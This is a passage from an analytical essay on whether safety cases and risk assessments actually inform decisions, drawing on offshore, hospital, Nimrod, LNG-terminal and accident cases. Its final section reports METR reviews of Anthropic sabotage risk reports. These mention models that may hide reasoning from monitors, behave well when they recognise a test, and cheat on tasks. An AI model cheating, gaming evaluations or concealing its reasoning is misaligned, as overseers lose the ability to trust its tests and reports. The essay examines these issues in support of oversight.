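Most of the notes had less effect. In a limited sample, about 10 per cent led to tangible safety improvements. The rest improved only the paperwork, with 45 per cent leading the operator to clarify its argument and 45 per cent leading it to supply more information. The regulator points out that operators who expect scrutiny may fix problems before they submit anything, and that this indirect effect could be as large as the direct one. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that complying with the rules would cost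 the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995, including money committed but not yet spent.

### What happened in other industries

Sujan and colleagues looked for evidence that safety cases work in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They found case studies and anecdotes, but no empirical evidence that rules requiring safety cases work better than rules that don't. Experts on each industry did quick literature reviews in early 2011, and two other experts checked each one. This method can miss studies, but the reviewers included supporters of safety cases, who had good reason to report any strong evidence they found.

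The closest thing to a test is a 2006 review of rules from 1999 that require operators of the most hazardous onshore chemical plants to write safety reports. The review found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. This is weak evidence for or against the rules, because major accidents are so rare that even a large improvement could take decades to detect.

A 2007 study suggested that serious train accidents per mile kept falling steadily through rail privatisation. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped sustain the decline while the industry was in upheaval. But a steady decline is also what one would expect if neither privatisation nor safety cases had much effect.

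Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet airliners have extremely low accident rates. An industry can therefore become very safe without them, though aviation had decades of experience with similar machines to learn from. Safety cases should add the most for new kinds of systems, which have no such record.

The reviewers also describe how safety cases go wrong. Reports on chemical plants often run to several hundred pages, and a company may pay consultants for a standard report without examining the risks at its own site. In the car industry, some documents did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. But a 2010 study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand suggested that the sector still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, despite problems in carrying them out. This finding is closer to what Clemen calls weak effectiveness than to strong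 effectiveness, because it concerns what people in the industry accept rather than how many accidents they have.

### Nine British hospitals

Between 2011 and 2016, nine hospital sites in the National Health Service took part in the Safer Clinical Systems programme. Teams of staff wrote safety cases for clinical pathways, the series of steps by which patients receive a kind of care, such as the prescribing of medicines on an acute ward. One team never finished its safety case. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 143 interviews and an analysis of 13 of the documents the programme produced.

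The teams did uncover hazards by mapping each pathway and looking for ways it could fail. The typical safety case listed 22 hazards, with a range of 5 to 99. One participant who had worked in the same hospital for years was surprised to learn what colleagues actually did. Staff fixed some of these problems themselves, especially poor communication and confusion about who was responsible for what.

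None of the 13 documents made an unambiguous claim, backed by a strong argument, that the pathway was safe. No site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. Some teams described what they had done instead of showing how safe the pathway had become, and some claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support. In the safety case with 99 possible failures, the author wrote that reliability was still unacceptably low and that the pathway needed a radical redesign.

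These documents failed as safety cases in the usual sense, but some of them were quite good warnings. One team told its hospital's board that the team's own processes were unsafe. The staff had reasons to be frank, since many hoped that evidence of danger would bring them money and attention, and they had no external regulator to satisfy. A company that needs a favourable conclusion before it can sell something has different incentives.

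Warnings alone often changed nothing. Many of the hazards came from staffing levels or incompatible computer systems, which neither the teams nor the hospital boards could easily fix. Senior leaders also had to choose between addressing a risk that a team had predicted and one that had already hurt somebody. One leader compared this to a council that waits for a death before it pays for a pedestrian crossing. Others worried that the press would obtain a document describing a hospital as unsafe, and that money would go to whichever pathway happened to have a safety case.

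The researchers also noticed that staff at one meeting discussed some hazards but didn't write them down, because they knew they couldn't fix them. Anyone who read only the finished document would not have known about these hazards.

Liberati and colleagues could say little about whether patients became safer, partly because the outcome data were poor. Sujan and Habli (2023), in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, argue that safety cases would still be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. Both had belonged to the programme's team, so they have useful experience of it but also an interest in its success.

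### The Nimrod

A Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ in an independent role.

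Work on the Nimrod safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers, including the risk of fire from a hot-air duct and a danger created by a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* dates the faulty placement of the duct to 1969, more than thirty years before work on the safety case began.

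Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe can treat its safety case as a way to document that belief instead of looking for unknown hazards. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the ministry contracted out the safety case and accepted it with little review or challenge, even though it was incomplete.

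Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but like an AI developer's clean release record, it can't rule out a rare fault. Part of that record must also come from an earlier version of the Nimrod, because the review's terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, date the introduction of this version to 1979.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the crash. His criticism of the work is persuasive, although the hazard was easier to recognize once investigators knew how the aircraft was lost. The Nimrod case also can't show how common such failures are, because safety cases for aircraft that didn't crash don't receive public inquiries.

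The finding compares the actual safety case with a good one. Judging whether the actual one did harm requires comparing it with no safety case. The Nimrod would probably have kept flying without one, since everyone thought it was safe. But the ministry might have spent the four years and the £400,000 on something more useful, and someone might have kept asking questions if there had been no finished document to consult for answers. Safety researchers use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify, and the Nimrod safety case seems to fit.

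Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, easy to understand and home-grown, among other qualities. Engineers who work on the aircraft are at least more likely to learn something from the document if they write it themselves.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in 2011. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest. Writing a safety case could make this tendency worse, because the aim is to support a favourable conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that the usual complaint is about cost, but Leveson suggested that safety cases may have other negative effects too.

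Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who build, assess or study such systems. Several thought it dangerous to give manufacturers so much freedom in what they argue, because manufacturers might overlook or leave out some aspect of safety. The researchers had invited 45 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in assurance cases.

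Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development. Supporters have long advised starting early, and seven of the nine people in Cheng and colleagues' study gave the same advice. Starting early makes it easier to change the design when the argument fails. But it does little to reduce bias, because an engineer can look for reassuring evidence from the first day of a project.

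Supporters can also point out that writing an argument down may expose its assumptions. A safety specialist with 25 years' experience told Cheng and colleagues that documenting an argument makes you notice an assumption and ask whether you have evidence for it. Three of the study's nine participants mentioned this sort of benefit. The benefit seems likely to depend on the writer's attitude, since the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had to write down their reasoning and did not question the assumption that mattered most.

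Independent review is a better answer to the objection, because a reviewer doesn't have to share the author's hopes. The offshore regulator's notes show that this can work. But reviewers need time and expertise, and Sujan and colleagues report that regulators are often short of both. They cite Rena Steinzor's argument that the American petrochemical industry should not adopt the British system because the industry's regulator lacked the resources to run it. Having an independent adviser also did not help in the case of the Nimrod.

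Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals use safety cases to set out the risks instead of trying to demonstrate acceptable safety. This seems to me the most direct reply to Leveson, because the people writing a safety case would no longer have to reach a favourable conclusion.

The hospital teams wrote documents of this kind, and some were very frank. But someone still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and anyone who wants approval has a reason to argue that they are.

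Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. None of these replies is based on measurements of how biased safety cases are, or of how much early drafting or outside review reduces the bias.

### How good is the evidence overall?

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method in the 1990s, so they have no obvious motive to understate its successes. They add that weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail, and that hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it.

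The main earlier work on the question is a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart and colleagues, who relied on published literature and on what people told them in interviews. Habli and colleagues take seven claims from it about assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
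- They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
- They deal with modern problems of certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches.
- They give a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

Habli and colleagues think that these claims are too broad to study easily. The first is hard to disprove because a supporter can say of any failure that the method wasn't suitable there. None of the seven is an outright claim that accidents become less common. A document could organise information well, speed up certification and protect a company in court without making anyone safer.

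They want researchers to explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to work, and then to compare rival explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases. They think it would be a waste of time to test whether safety cases have any effect, because safety cases certainly have the effect of using money that could have gone to other safety work.

The cases above suggest three ways that safety cases might affect safety. First, engineers may discover hazards as they write and then fix them. The hospitals support the first part of this explanation, but staff could fix only some of the hazards they found. Second, the benefit may come from a regulator who can refuse permission, which fits the offshore record fairly well. Third, the finished document may reassure people so that they stop looking for hazards, as may have happened with the Nimrod. All three could be true in different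 places, so a company could not tell from an average effect across industries which one to expect.

Habli and colleagues give an example of a suitable study, which would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the paperwork for an existing software standard. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to see how well engineers understood how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count safety incidents over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might do little for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduce incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. Case studies, in which researchers watch engineers write and use a real safety case, are more practical and could show whether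 the engineers changed a design because of what they had written.

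## How to tell a document that informs from one that restates a presumption

Reading a document closely is not enough to tell whether it changed the decision-makers' minds or only repeated what they already thought, because the two kinds may look much the same. The reader also has to ask what else the writers could have found and what the decision-makers would have done about it.

Suppose an executive plans to release a model and a colleague offers to analyse the risks first. However accurate the analysis is, it can improve the decision only if at least one finding the colleague might report would change what the executive does. Decision analysts use this idea to calculate the value of information, which is how much the chance to learn something raises the expected value of a decision.

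The test depends on what the analysis could have found, so a report that finds nothing wrong can still pass if it would have identified a problem had there been one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing an acceptable model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one costs 100, and withholding either is worth 0. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release and withholding are equally good when

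10(1 − p) − 100p = 0, which gives p = 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent.

An executive who puts the danger at 5 per cent should therefore release the model, because the expected value of release is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Suppose she can first commission one of three documents. Document A would warn her about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of acceptable ones. Document B would warn her about 10 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of acceptable ones, and document C about 2 per cent of each.

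If 50 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, then with document A the executive gets warnings about 40 of the dangerous models and 19 of the 950 acceptable ones. By withholding all 59, she avoids losses of 4,000 and gives up gains of 190. The net gain is 3,810, so document A is worth 3.81 per model. With document B, she gets warnings about only 5 dangerous models and the same 19 acceptable ones, so it is worth 0.31 per model.

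With document C she gets warnings about 1 dangerous model and 19 acceptable ones. A model with a warning therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, chance of being dangerous, which is what she believed before she read anything, so she should ignore the warning and release the model. If she followed the warnings out of caution, she would lose 0.09 per model.

A document's diagnostic value is how many times more likely it is to contain a warning if the model is dangerous than if it is acceptable. For document A, this is 80/2, or 40.

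| Document | Diagnostic value | Gain for an executive who starts at 5% | Starting beliefs at which it can change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.81 | About 0.25% to 33% |
| B | 5 | 0.31 | About 2% to 9.8% |
| C | 1 | 0 | None |

The last column shows how strong a presumption has to be before the document makes no difference to the decision. An executive who starts at 0.1 per cent would put the danger at only 3.8 per cent after a warning from A, and would release the model. That isn't irrational, but the source of the 0.1 per cent then matters much more than anything in the document.

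Diagnostic value measures the strength of a warning, and a favourable document can be weak evidence even when a warning would be fairly strong evidence. A warning in document B multiplies the odds of danger by five, but the absence of one barely changes them, because the writers miss nine dangerous models in ten. This matters because most documents are favourable. Out of 1,000 models, A would be favourable for 941 and B for 976, so the executive can learn almost nothing from a single favourable document about which kind she has.

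Nobody knows these rates for real risk documents. Real choices also have more than two options, and adding a third, such as release with closer monitoring, usually means that more findings could change the decision.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a second executive looks at the same model and puts the chance that it is dangerous at 15 per cent. Without a document, he would withhold the model, because he estimates the expected value of releasing it at −6.5. His colleague, who puts the chance at 5 per cent, would release it.

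If both read a favourable document A, her estimate falls to about 1.1 per cent and his to about 3.5 per cent. Both are below the 9.1 per cent threshold, so they agree to release. If they instead read a favourable document B, her estimate is about 4.6 per cent and his is about 13.9 per cent. They still disagree, even though both accept everything in the document, so whether the model is released depends on which of them is in charge.

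The same document can also be worth different amounts to different people. Document B is worth nothing to the cautious executive, because he would withhold the model whatever the document's result. Document A is worth 5.33 to him, more than to his colleague, because it would usually let him release a model he would otherwise have withheld.

A burden of proof determines what people do when the evidence is too weak to change their decision. It depends partly on how likely they think the danger is and partly on how much they think an accident would matter, so two people who agree on every probability can still want opposite decisions. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 per cent. Even after a favourable document A, both executives' estimates would then be at least slightly above that threshold, and both should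 withhold the model.

An organisation can also reverse its burden of proof without announcing it. NASA originally designed the space shuttle so that no debris should come off the external fuel tank. When a large piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle on an early flight, NASA's rules required proof that this was no threat before it could close the matter. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) traces how this burden changed over the following flights. By the time foam struck Columbia's wing in January 2003, managers wanted engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe. The engineers needed images of the damage to do this and had no power to collect them, but nobody passed on their request.

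### Rival reports on gas terminals

The two executives disagreed about a report they both accepted. People with different presumptions often commission their own reports instead, as happened in a long dispute in California.

In 1974 a company representing several gas utilities applied to build terminals for liquefied natural gas at three sites on the California coast, including Oxnard. The main fear was that a large spill would form a cloud of flammable vapour that could drift over homes before catching fire. Lathrop (1980), in *The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting*, reports that the company's consultants and the federal regulator's staff both found the risk at Oxnard extremely low or negligible. The city then hired its own consultants, who estimated about 5.7 deaths a year, roughly 380 times the company's figure, which was equivalent to about one death every 67 years.

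The city's consultants had built their estimate from assumptions and results in the two earlier studies and some Coast Guard work. That makes the gap more worrying, because it suggests that analysts could start with much of the same material and get almost any answer, depending on how they combined it.

The city's report also described several worst-case accidents, with vapour clouds covering up to 70,000 people, but gave no probabilities. According to William Ahern, who took part in the process, these descriptions "electrified opposition" to the terminal. In September 1977 the state legislature passed a law that ruled out Oxnard. Lathrop thinks it might have passed anyway, but the worst cases seem to have had more political influence than all the calculations.

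A document can therefore affect a decision without being very informative. The worst-case scenarios for the Oxnard terminal did contain some information, because nobody could have described 70,000 people under a cloud at a remote site. But they didn't show how likely the accident was, and an analyst could have written the same scenarios whether the terminal was well or badly built. Lathrop reasonably defends the people who took the scenarios seriously by suggesting that they may have doubted whether experts could estimate such small probabilities without setting them too low.

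The legislators also needed to decide how far a terminal should be from people's homes. Their staff consulted several studies of how far a flammable cloud could travel, and the answers ranged from 1 mile to 50. The law allowed an average of no more than 10 people per square mile within one mile of a terminal, and no more than 60 within four miles. Lathrop found that the staff had chosen from the range of distances by intuition, although the studies made the rules look technical.

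*The Risk Analysis Controversy* (Kunreuther and Ley, 1982) includes a comparison by Christoph Mandl and Lathrop of reports on four terminals in the United States and Europe. Three of the reports covered Point Conception, a remote site in California. Their estimates of the yearly chance of a spill of 10,000 to 25,000 cubic metres ranged from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, but all three concluded that the risk was acceptable or very low.

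The three estimates of expected deaths ranged from one death in 100,000 years to one in a million years, a much narrower spread than the estimates of spills. A sceptic could take this agreement as proof that the conclusions came first, but a more innocent explanation is that only about 130 people lived within 10 kilometres of the site. With so few people nearby, the analysts could disagree enormously about the chance of a spill and still be right to agree that few people would die.

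Both explanations imply that the reports had little chance of changing anyone's mind about the danger to local people. But the regulator still needed to learn whether the site could survive an earthquake, and a bad answer could have stopped the project. Geologists had found faults in the area, and a federal appeals court sent the case back because the regulator had not considered all the available data on them.

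At Mossmorran in Scotland, a residents' action group studied the shipping hazards and found that the risk to individuals was high compared with other man-made risks. Consultants for the local councils saw no reason to doubt that the plant could be acceptably safe. It is hard to say who was right, because the two reports covered different parts of the system and the consultants described the chances of accidents in words such as "low" instead of numbers.

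Kunreuther and Ley warn that private consultants can be biased toward the answer their clients want. But Mandl and Lathrop found that no report was consistently more optimistic than the others. Each made cautious assumptions on some points and less cautious ones on others, which would be unlikely if the analysts had pushed every number in the same direction. Mandl and Lathrop also judged the reports clearly better than less systematic ways of finding weaknesses in a terminal. This is an informed opinion, but they did not test the reports against the alternatives.

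### Several teams, one chemical plant

The gas terminals are an imperfect test of how much the analyst matters, because the sites, designs and definitions of risk differed. Having several teams analyse the same plant is a cleaner test. European researchers have done this more than once with chemical plants. Rae and Alexander cite one such exercise, published in 1992, as evidence that the answer can depend heavily on who does the analysis. A later project, ASSURANCE, aimed to identify the sources of uncertainty and, according to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, how they could affect decisions based on the results.

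The second aim is more useful for judging a document. Two teams might put the yearly chance of a fatal leak at a plant at one in 10,000 and one in a million. Their disagreement doesn't matter if the authorities would forbid the plant only above one in 1,000, but if the limit is one in 100,000, whether the plant opens depends on which team's estimate is used. A developer could learn a lot from having two teams write a risk report separately. Agreement would be only modest evidence that they were right, since they might share a presumption, but estimates on opposite sides of the limit would show that the evidence had not settled the question.

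### How analysts fill the gaps

Different teams can honestly reach different answers because the evidence almost always has gaps. Analysts have to fill those gaps with assumptions, and more than one assumption may be reasonable. The US National Research Council called these choices "inference options" in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), its report on how agencies assess health risks.

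Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10 per cent of rats at a dose of 100 units, and people take in 0.01 units. Nobody can run an experiment large enough to measure the effect at such a low dose. If the analyst assumes that risk is proportional to dose, the human risk is one in 100,000. If the risk instead falls with the square of the dose, it is one in a billion. If there is a safe threshold above 0.01 units, the risk is zero. All three assumptions fit the rat data equally well. An agency that acts on risks above one in a million would regulate the chemical under the first assumption and leave it alone under the other two.

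A reader may see a page of toxicology and a precise final figure and not notice that the decision depended on a single sentence about the shape of a curve. This is one of the main ways a presumption can enter a document without anyone being dishonest.

The cautious option isn't always obvious. Several of the gas-terminal reports assumed that each person a vapour cloud reached had a fixed chance of igniting it, for example by using a car or an oven. Federal staff put this chance at 0.25 per cent, and the gas company's consultants put it at 10 per cent. If the cloud reaches 100 people and the chances are independent, it has about a 22 per cent chance of catching fire on the federal figure (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰) and is almost certain to catch fire on the company's.

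At Point Conception the company's assumption was more pessimistic, because with the federal figure the cloud might pass over the few local people and never burn. But Mandl and Lathrop point out that the effect reverses at Wilhelmshaven in Germany, where 43,000 people lived within 10 kilometres. There the cloud would almost certainly ignite on either figure, and the lower one would let it spread over more people before igniting. An assumption that an analyst correctly calls "conservative" at one site may therefore not be conservative at another.

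The National Research Council recommended that agencies write guidelines on which assumptions to use. Such guidelines make it harder for an analyst to choose an assumption to get a particular answer. But every report written under the same guideline will share its presumption, so ten reports that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

### Probative blindness

The analysts discussed so far disagreed honestly about weak evidence. People can also run a test for danger that would not have found it, or find danger and remain just as confident as before. Either way, they end up more confident than the results justify. This is called probative blindness, and it seems to have affected the Nimrod's safety case. Rae and Alexander looked for examples in the official reports on four sets of accidents.

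In January 2013 lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners, causing a fire on one and forcing the other to make an emergency landing. The manufacturer had CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and had rejected fewer than 1 per cent. Investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show either defect. For these defects the inspection was like document C, because a battery would have passed whether or not it had them.

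The same manufacturer had driven a nail through a battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to the others. It documented only one such test, which was not done on the final design or at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and concluded that the failure would not spread. The company that designed the power subsystem relied on this conclusion in its analysis, Boeing relied on that company's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's.

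How much four favourable reviews should reassure a decider depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and each is as good as document A, together they would lower the cautious executive's 15 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. If the later reviewers only accept what the first one found, he should stay at 3.5 per cent, and a decider who counts signatures will badly overestimate how much the reviewers have checked.

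A good test can also lose its value if people don't accept a bad result. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether the cement in a well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, which should then have stayed low, but it rose, and it rose again when they repeated the test. They attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside was squeezing the pipe. They then measured a different pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and counted that as a pass even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

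Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it gives a favourable result "double dipping". In the worked example, suppose that a company runs the analysis behind document A up to four times and stops at the first favourable result. If the runs are independent, the chance of a warning about a dangerous model falls from 80 per cent to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. After a favourable report, the cautious executive should then put the probability that the model is dangerous at 9.4 per cent, which is slightly too high for release. If he doesn't know about the earlier runs, he will put it at 3.5 per cent and release the model.

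On the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, bad news got weaker as it passed up the organisation. Engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from foam that had hit the shuttle, and it predicted a dangerous amount. They believed the model exaggerated, so they used their own judgement to reduce the estimate. But they were using Crater far outside the range of impacts for which it had been validated, and they were not very confident in their answer. The mission's managers heard the conclusion but little of the engineers' doubt about it.

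The fourth case shows that an analysis can leave people knowing less than before. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and four installers died. Two of them were electrocuted while using metal staples to fix foil insulation. Industry representatives had warned officials about this danger at an early meeting and described deaths in New Zealand. Officials then held workshops with outside risk consultants, and the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety, which earlier drafts of the project plan had covered. The consultants later said they had only run the process and the department was supposed to know the risks. The department said it had hired the consultants as the experts.

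Rae and Alexander suggest that this sort of blindness is more likely when there is a strong prior belief in safety, a focus on compliance, or no time in the schedule to fix what the analysis might find. They also suggest it is more likely when writers think success means finding no problems, or when they work separately from the people who design or run the system.

These ideas are plausible, and the authors present them as cautious hypotheses. They chose all four cases because something had gone badly wrong, and they had no comparison group of projects that went well. They also think the same conditions exist in many, and perhaps most, organisations with safety-critical systems. If so, the conditions must also be common where no accident happens. Finding them is a good reason to look harder at a document, but it can't show on its own that the document is worthless.

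### Is it bad if nobody changes their mind?

Rae and Alexander identify probative blindness in practice by looking for a safety activity that people intended or believed would provide new information, but that did not change the organisation's beliefs about safety. They look for a change in belief because it may leave traces in what people do, whereas one can usually judge only in hindsight whether a belief was correct. They have to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, since someone who knew of a danger and was careless could behave like someone who didn't know.

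The problem with this criterion is that even a sound test will change very little if a system is safe and its operators already know it. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a favourable document A lowers her estimate to 0.1 per cent. She will still release the model. But a warning would have raised her estimate to about 17 per cent and stopped the release, so the document was worth having.

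Beliefs can also change more than they should. If the cautious executive mistakes a favourable document B for a favourable document A, his estimate will drop from 15 per cent to 3.5 per cent when it should have dropped only to 13.9 per cent. Rae and Alexander worry about exactly this, confidence rising more than the evidence justifies, but their criterion wouldn't detect it because his belief did change. The nail test may be an example, since the manufacturer's conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure.

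Rae and Alexander give a better criterion elsewhere in the same paper. They observe that regulators usually assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger, and that the activity is blind where this assumption is false. This criterion is close to diagnostic value, and it handles both difficult cases correctly. The sound check of a safe system passes because it would have caught a fault, and the CT scan fails because it would not have, whatever anyone came to believe.

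This test is harder to apply, because an outsider can see that a company released a model on schedule but can't see what the report would have looked like if the model had been dangerous. Sometimes this can be checked directly, for instance by giving inspectors a battery with a known defect and seeing whether they report it. A company's record over many documents can also help, since one unchanged decision proves nothing. If 50 reports on new and poorly understood systems never lead to a delay, a repair or a further test, either the systems are remarkably safe or the people writing the reports are missing problems.

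### The case for making reasoning visible

An analysis might be valuable even if it adds no evidence. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst, made an influential argument of this kind in *A Theory of Requisite Decision Models* (1984). He called a model "requisite" if its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The people who own the problem build the model with the help of specialists and revise it until it no longer gives them new intuitions. The aim is a shared understanding that is good enough to act on, so the model can be simple and leave a great deal out.

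Before they write anything down, each of the two executives may think that the other is reckless or timid, or hasn't understood the test results. A one-page model would show them that they agree on the costs and the evidence, and disagree only about whether the starting estimate should be 5 or 15 per cent. They could then discuss why they chose those figures, or look for a test that would lead them both to the same decision.

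A simple shared model could also have helped in California, where Lathrop found that no single body weighed safety against cost and the environment. The legislature set the rule on remote sites, one commission ranked the sites mainly on environmental grounds, and another chose between them mainly on cost and speed. Ahern, speaking for himself rather than his agency, thought the rule had almost certainly excluded better sites. The model could have shown legislators roughly what they were giving up, even if they had then kept the rule.

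Phillips's test for when to stop can fail when people share a presumption, because they may run out of new intuitions quickly if nobody in the room has a different view. The model would then be requisite for them even if it were wrong. Shared understanding is most useful when the group includes someone who expects to disagree, and outsiders can benefit from a written model only if they are allowed to see it.

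### When analysis legitimises a choice

If a document presents a choice as the result of analysis when people had made it for other reasons, readers may trust the decision more than they should. Joanne Linnerooth, writing in Kunreuther and Ley's book, found that participants in the California dispute used risk studies to persuade others and support their positions, not just to report results.

How people frame a question can determine much of the answer before the analysis begins. The gas company asked the authorities to approve particular sites, so most of the argument was about whether those sites were safe enough, and whether California needed a terminal came up only in that context. Mandl and Lathrop similarly argue that if officials commission a risk assessment after choosing a site, the analysts may recommend a better valve or a stronger tank but are very unlikely to conclude that the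 site is hopeless. The resulting report can be honest and make the terminal safer, but a reader could still wrongly take it as evidence that the officials had chosen a good site.

In a harsher example, from the Australian insulation programme, officials told the responsible minister that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". They did not tell him that the department had identified the risks itself, or that the consultants had no expertise in them. He later told the inquiry that he had not asked how much risk remained, because the briefing had gone on to describe how officials would manage it.

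Justifying a decision after making it can be legitimate. A company may have good reasons that it never wrote down, and the public is better off if it explains them. The harm comes when people treat the explanation as a test that the decision could have failed.

The worked example shows roughly how large that harm could be. Suppose a regulator starts from the cautious executive's estimate of 15 per cent and receives a favourable document B with the same format, length and vocabulary as document A. If the regulator treats B as equivalent to A, it will put the danger at 3.5 per cent and allow the release. But B justifies lowering the estimate only to 13.9 per cent, which gives the release an expected value of about −5.3. The regulator would have refused the release with no document, so B has made the decision worse, although every sentence in it may be accurate.

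The regulator can partly protect itself by asking what result would have stopped the release, and whether the company wrote that down before it ran the tests. Rae and Alexander note that the investigators of the 787 fires criticised the lack of objective criteria for inspecting the batteries, and that the last pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon could not have passed if the crew had applied its criteria strictly. A limit set in advance doesn't guarantee that the test is good, since the company may choose one it knows it can meet. But it gives the regulator a specific claim to challenge and makes it much harder for the company to call a bad result good afterwards.

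## What outside reviewers found in AI risk documents

Outsiders have rarely had the time and access to check an AI developer's risk document closely. METR has published reviews of three Anthropic documents, and another team has examined a Google DeepMind safety case. The reviewers checked whether each document's evidence supported its conclusion and, in places, whether that evidence could have turned out to contradict it. Their reviews can't show whether a document changed a release decision.

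### An assurance that needed a second look

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible" because the models were unreliable on complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

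METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. The reviewers had seen much more than the public would, including the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the company's answers to a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. They also wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

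Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can read it for signs of bad intent. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if training has penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts. In one of its answers, Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Even a very careful reader could not have found this problem in the document, because the company itself had got the fact wrong.

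METR still thought that Opus 4 might follow a misaligned goal "instinctively", without writing anything about it. It also thought that Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that its models had behaved well only because they recognised a test. Neither point worried METR much, because the models' abilities were limited. An earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed.

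METR also advised Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it matters more to anyone trying to work out whether the document informed a decision.

### Good behaviour in tests

Anthropic also described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The model was already public when METR reviewed the report in February and March 2026. METR again had the unredacted text and an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion but raised two main objections to the argument.

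METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Many of these tests put the model in an invented situation where a misaligned model might be tempted to misbehave. If the model can tell that the situation is artificial, it may behave well there even if it would misbehave elsewhere, and the test would miss the problem. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For example, METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it had not tested the two models in identical conditions. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but tests that miss small problems may also miss larger ones.

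METR added that Anthropic had not said even roughly how much or what kind of misbehaviour would suggest that the model had dangerous goals. METR called this minor too, although without such a standard the company could call almost any result safe.

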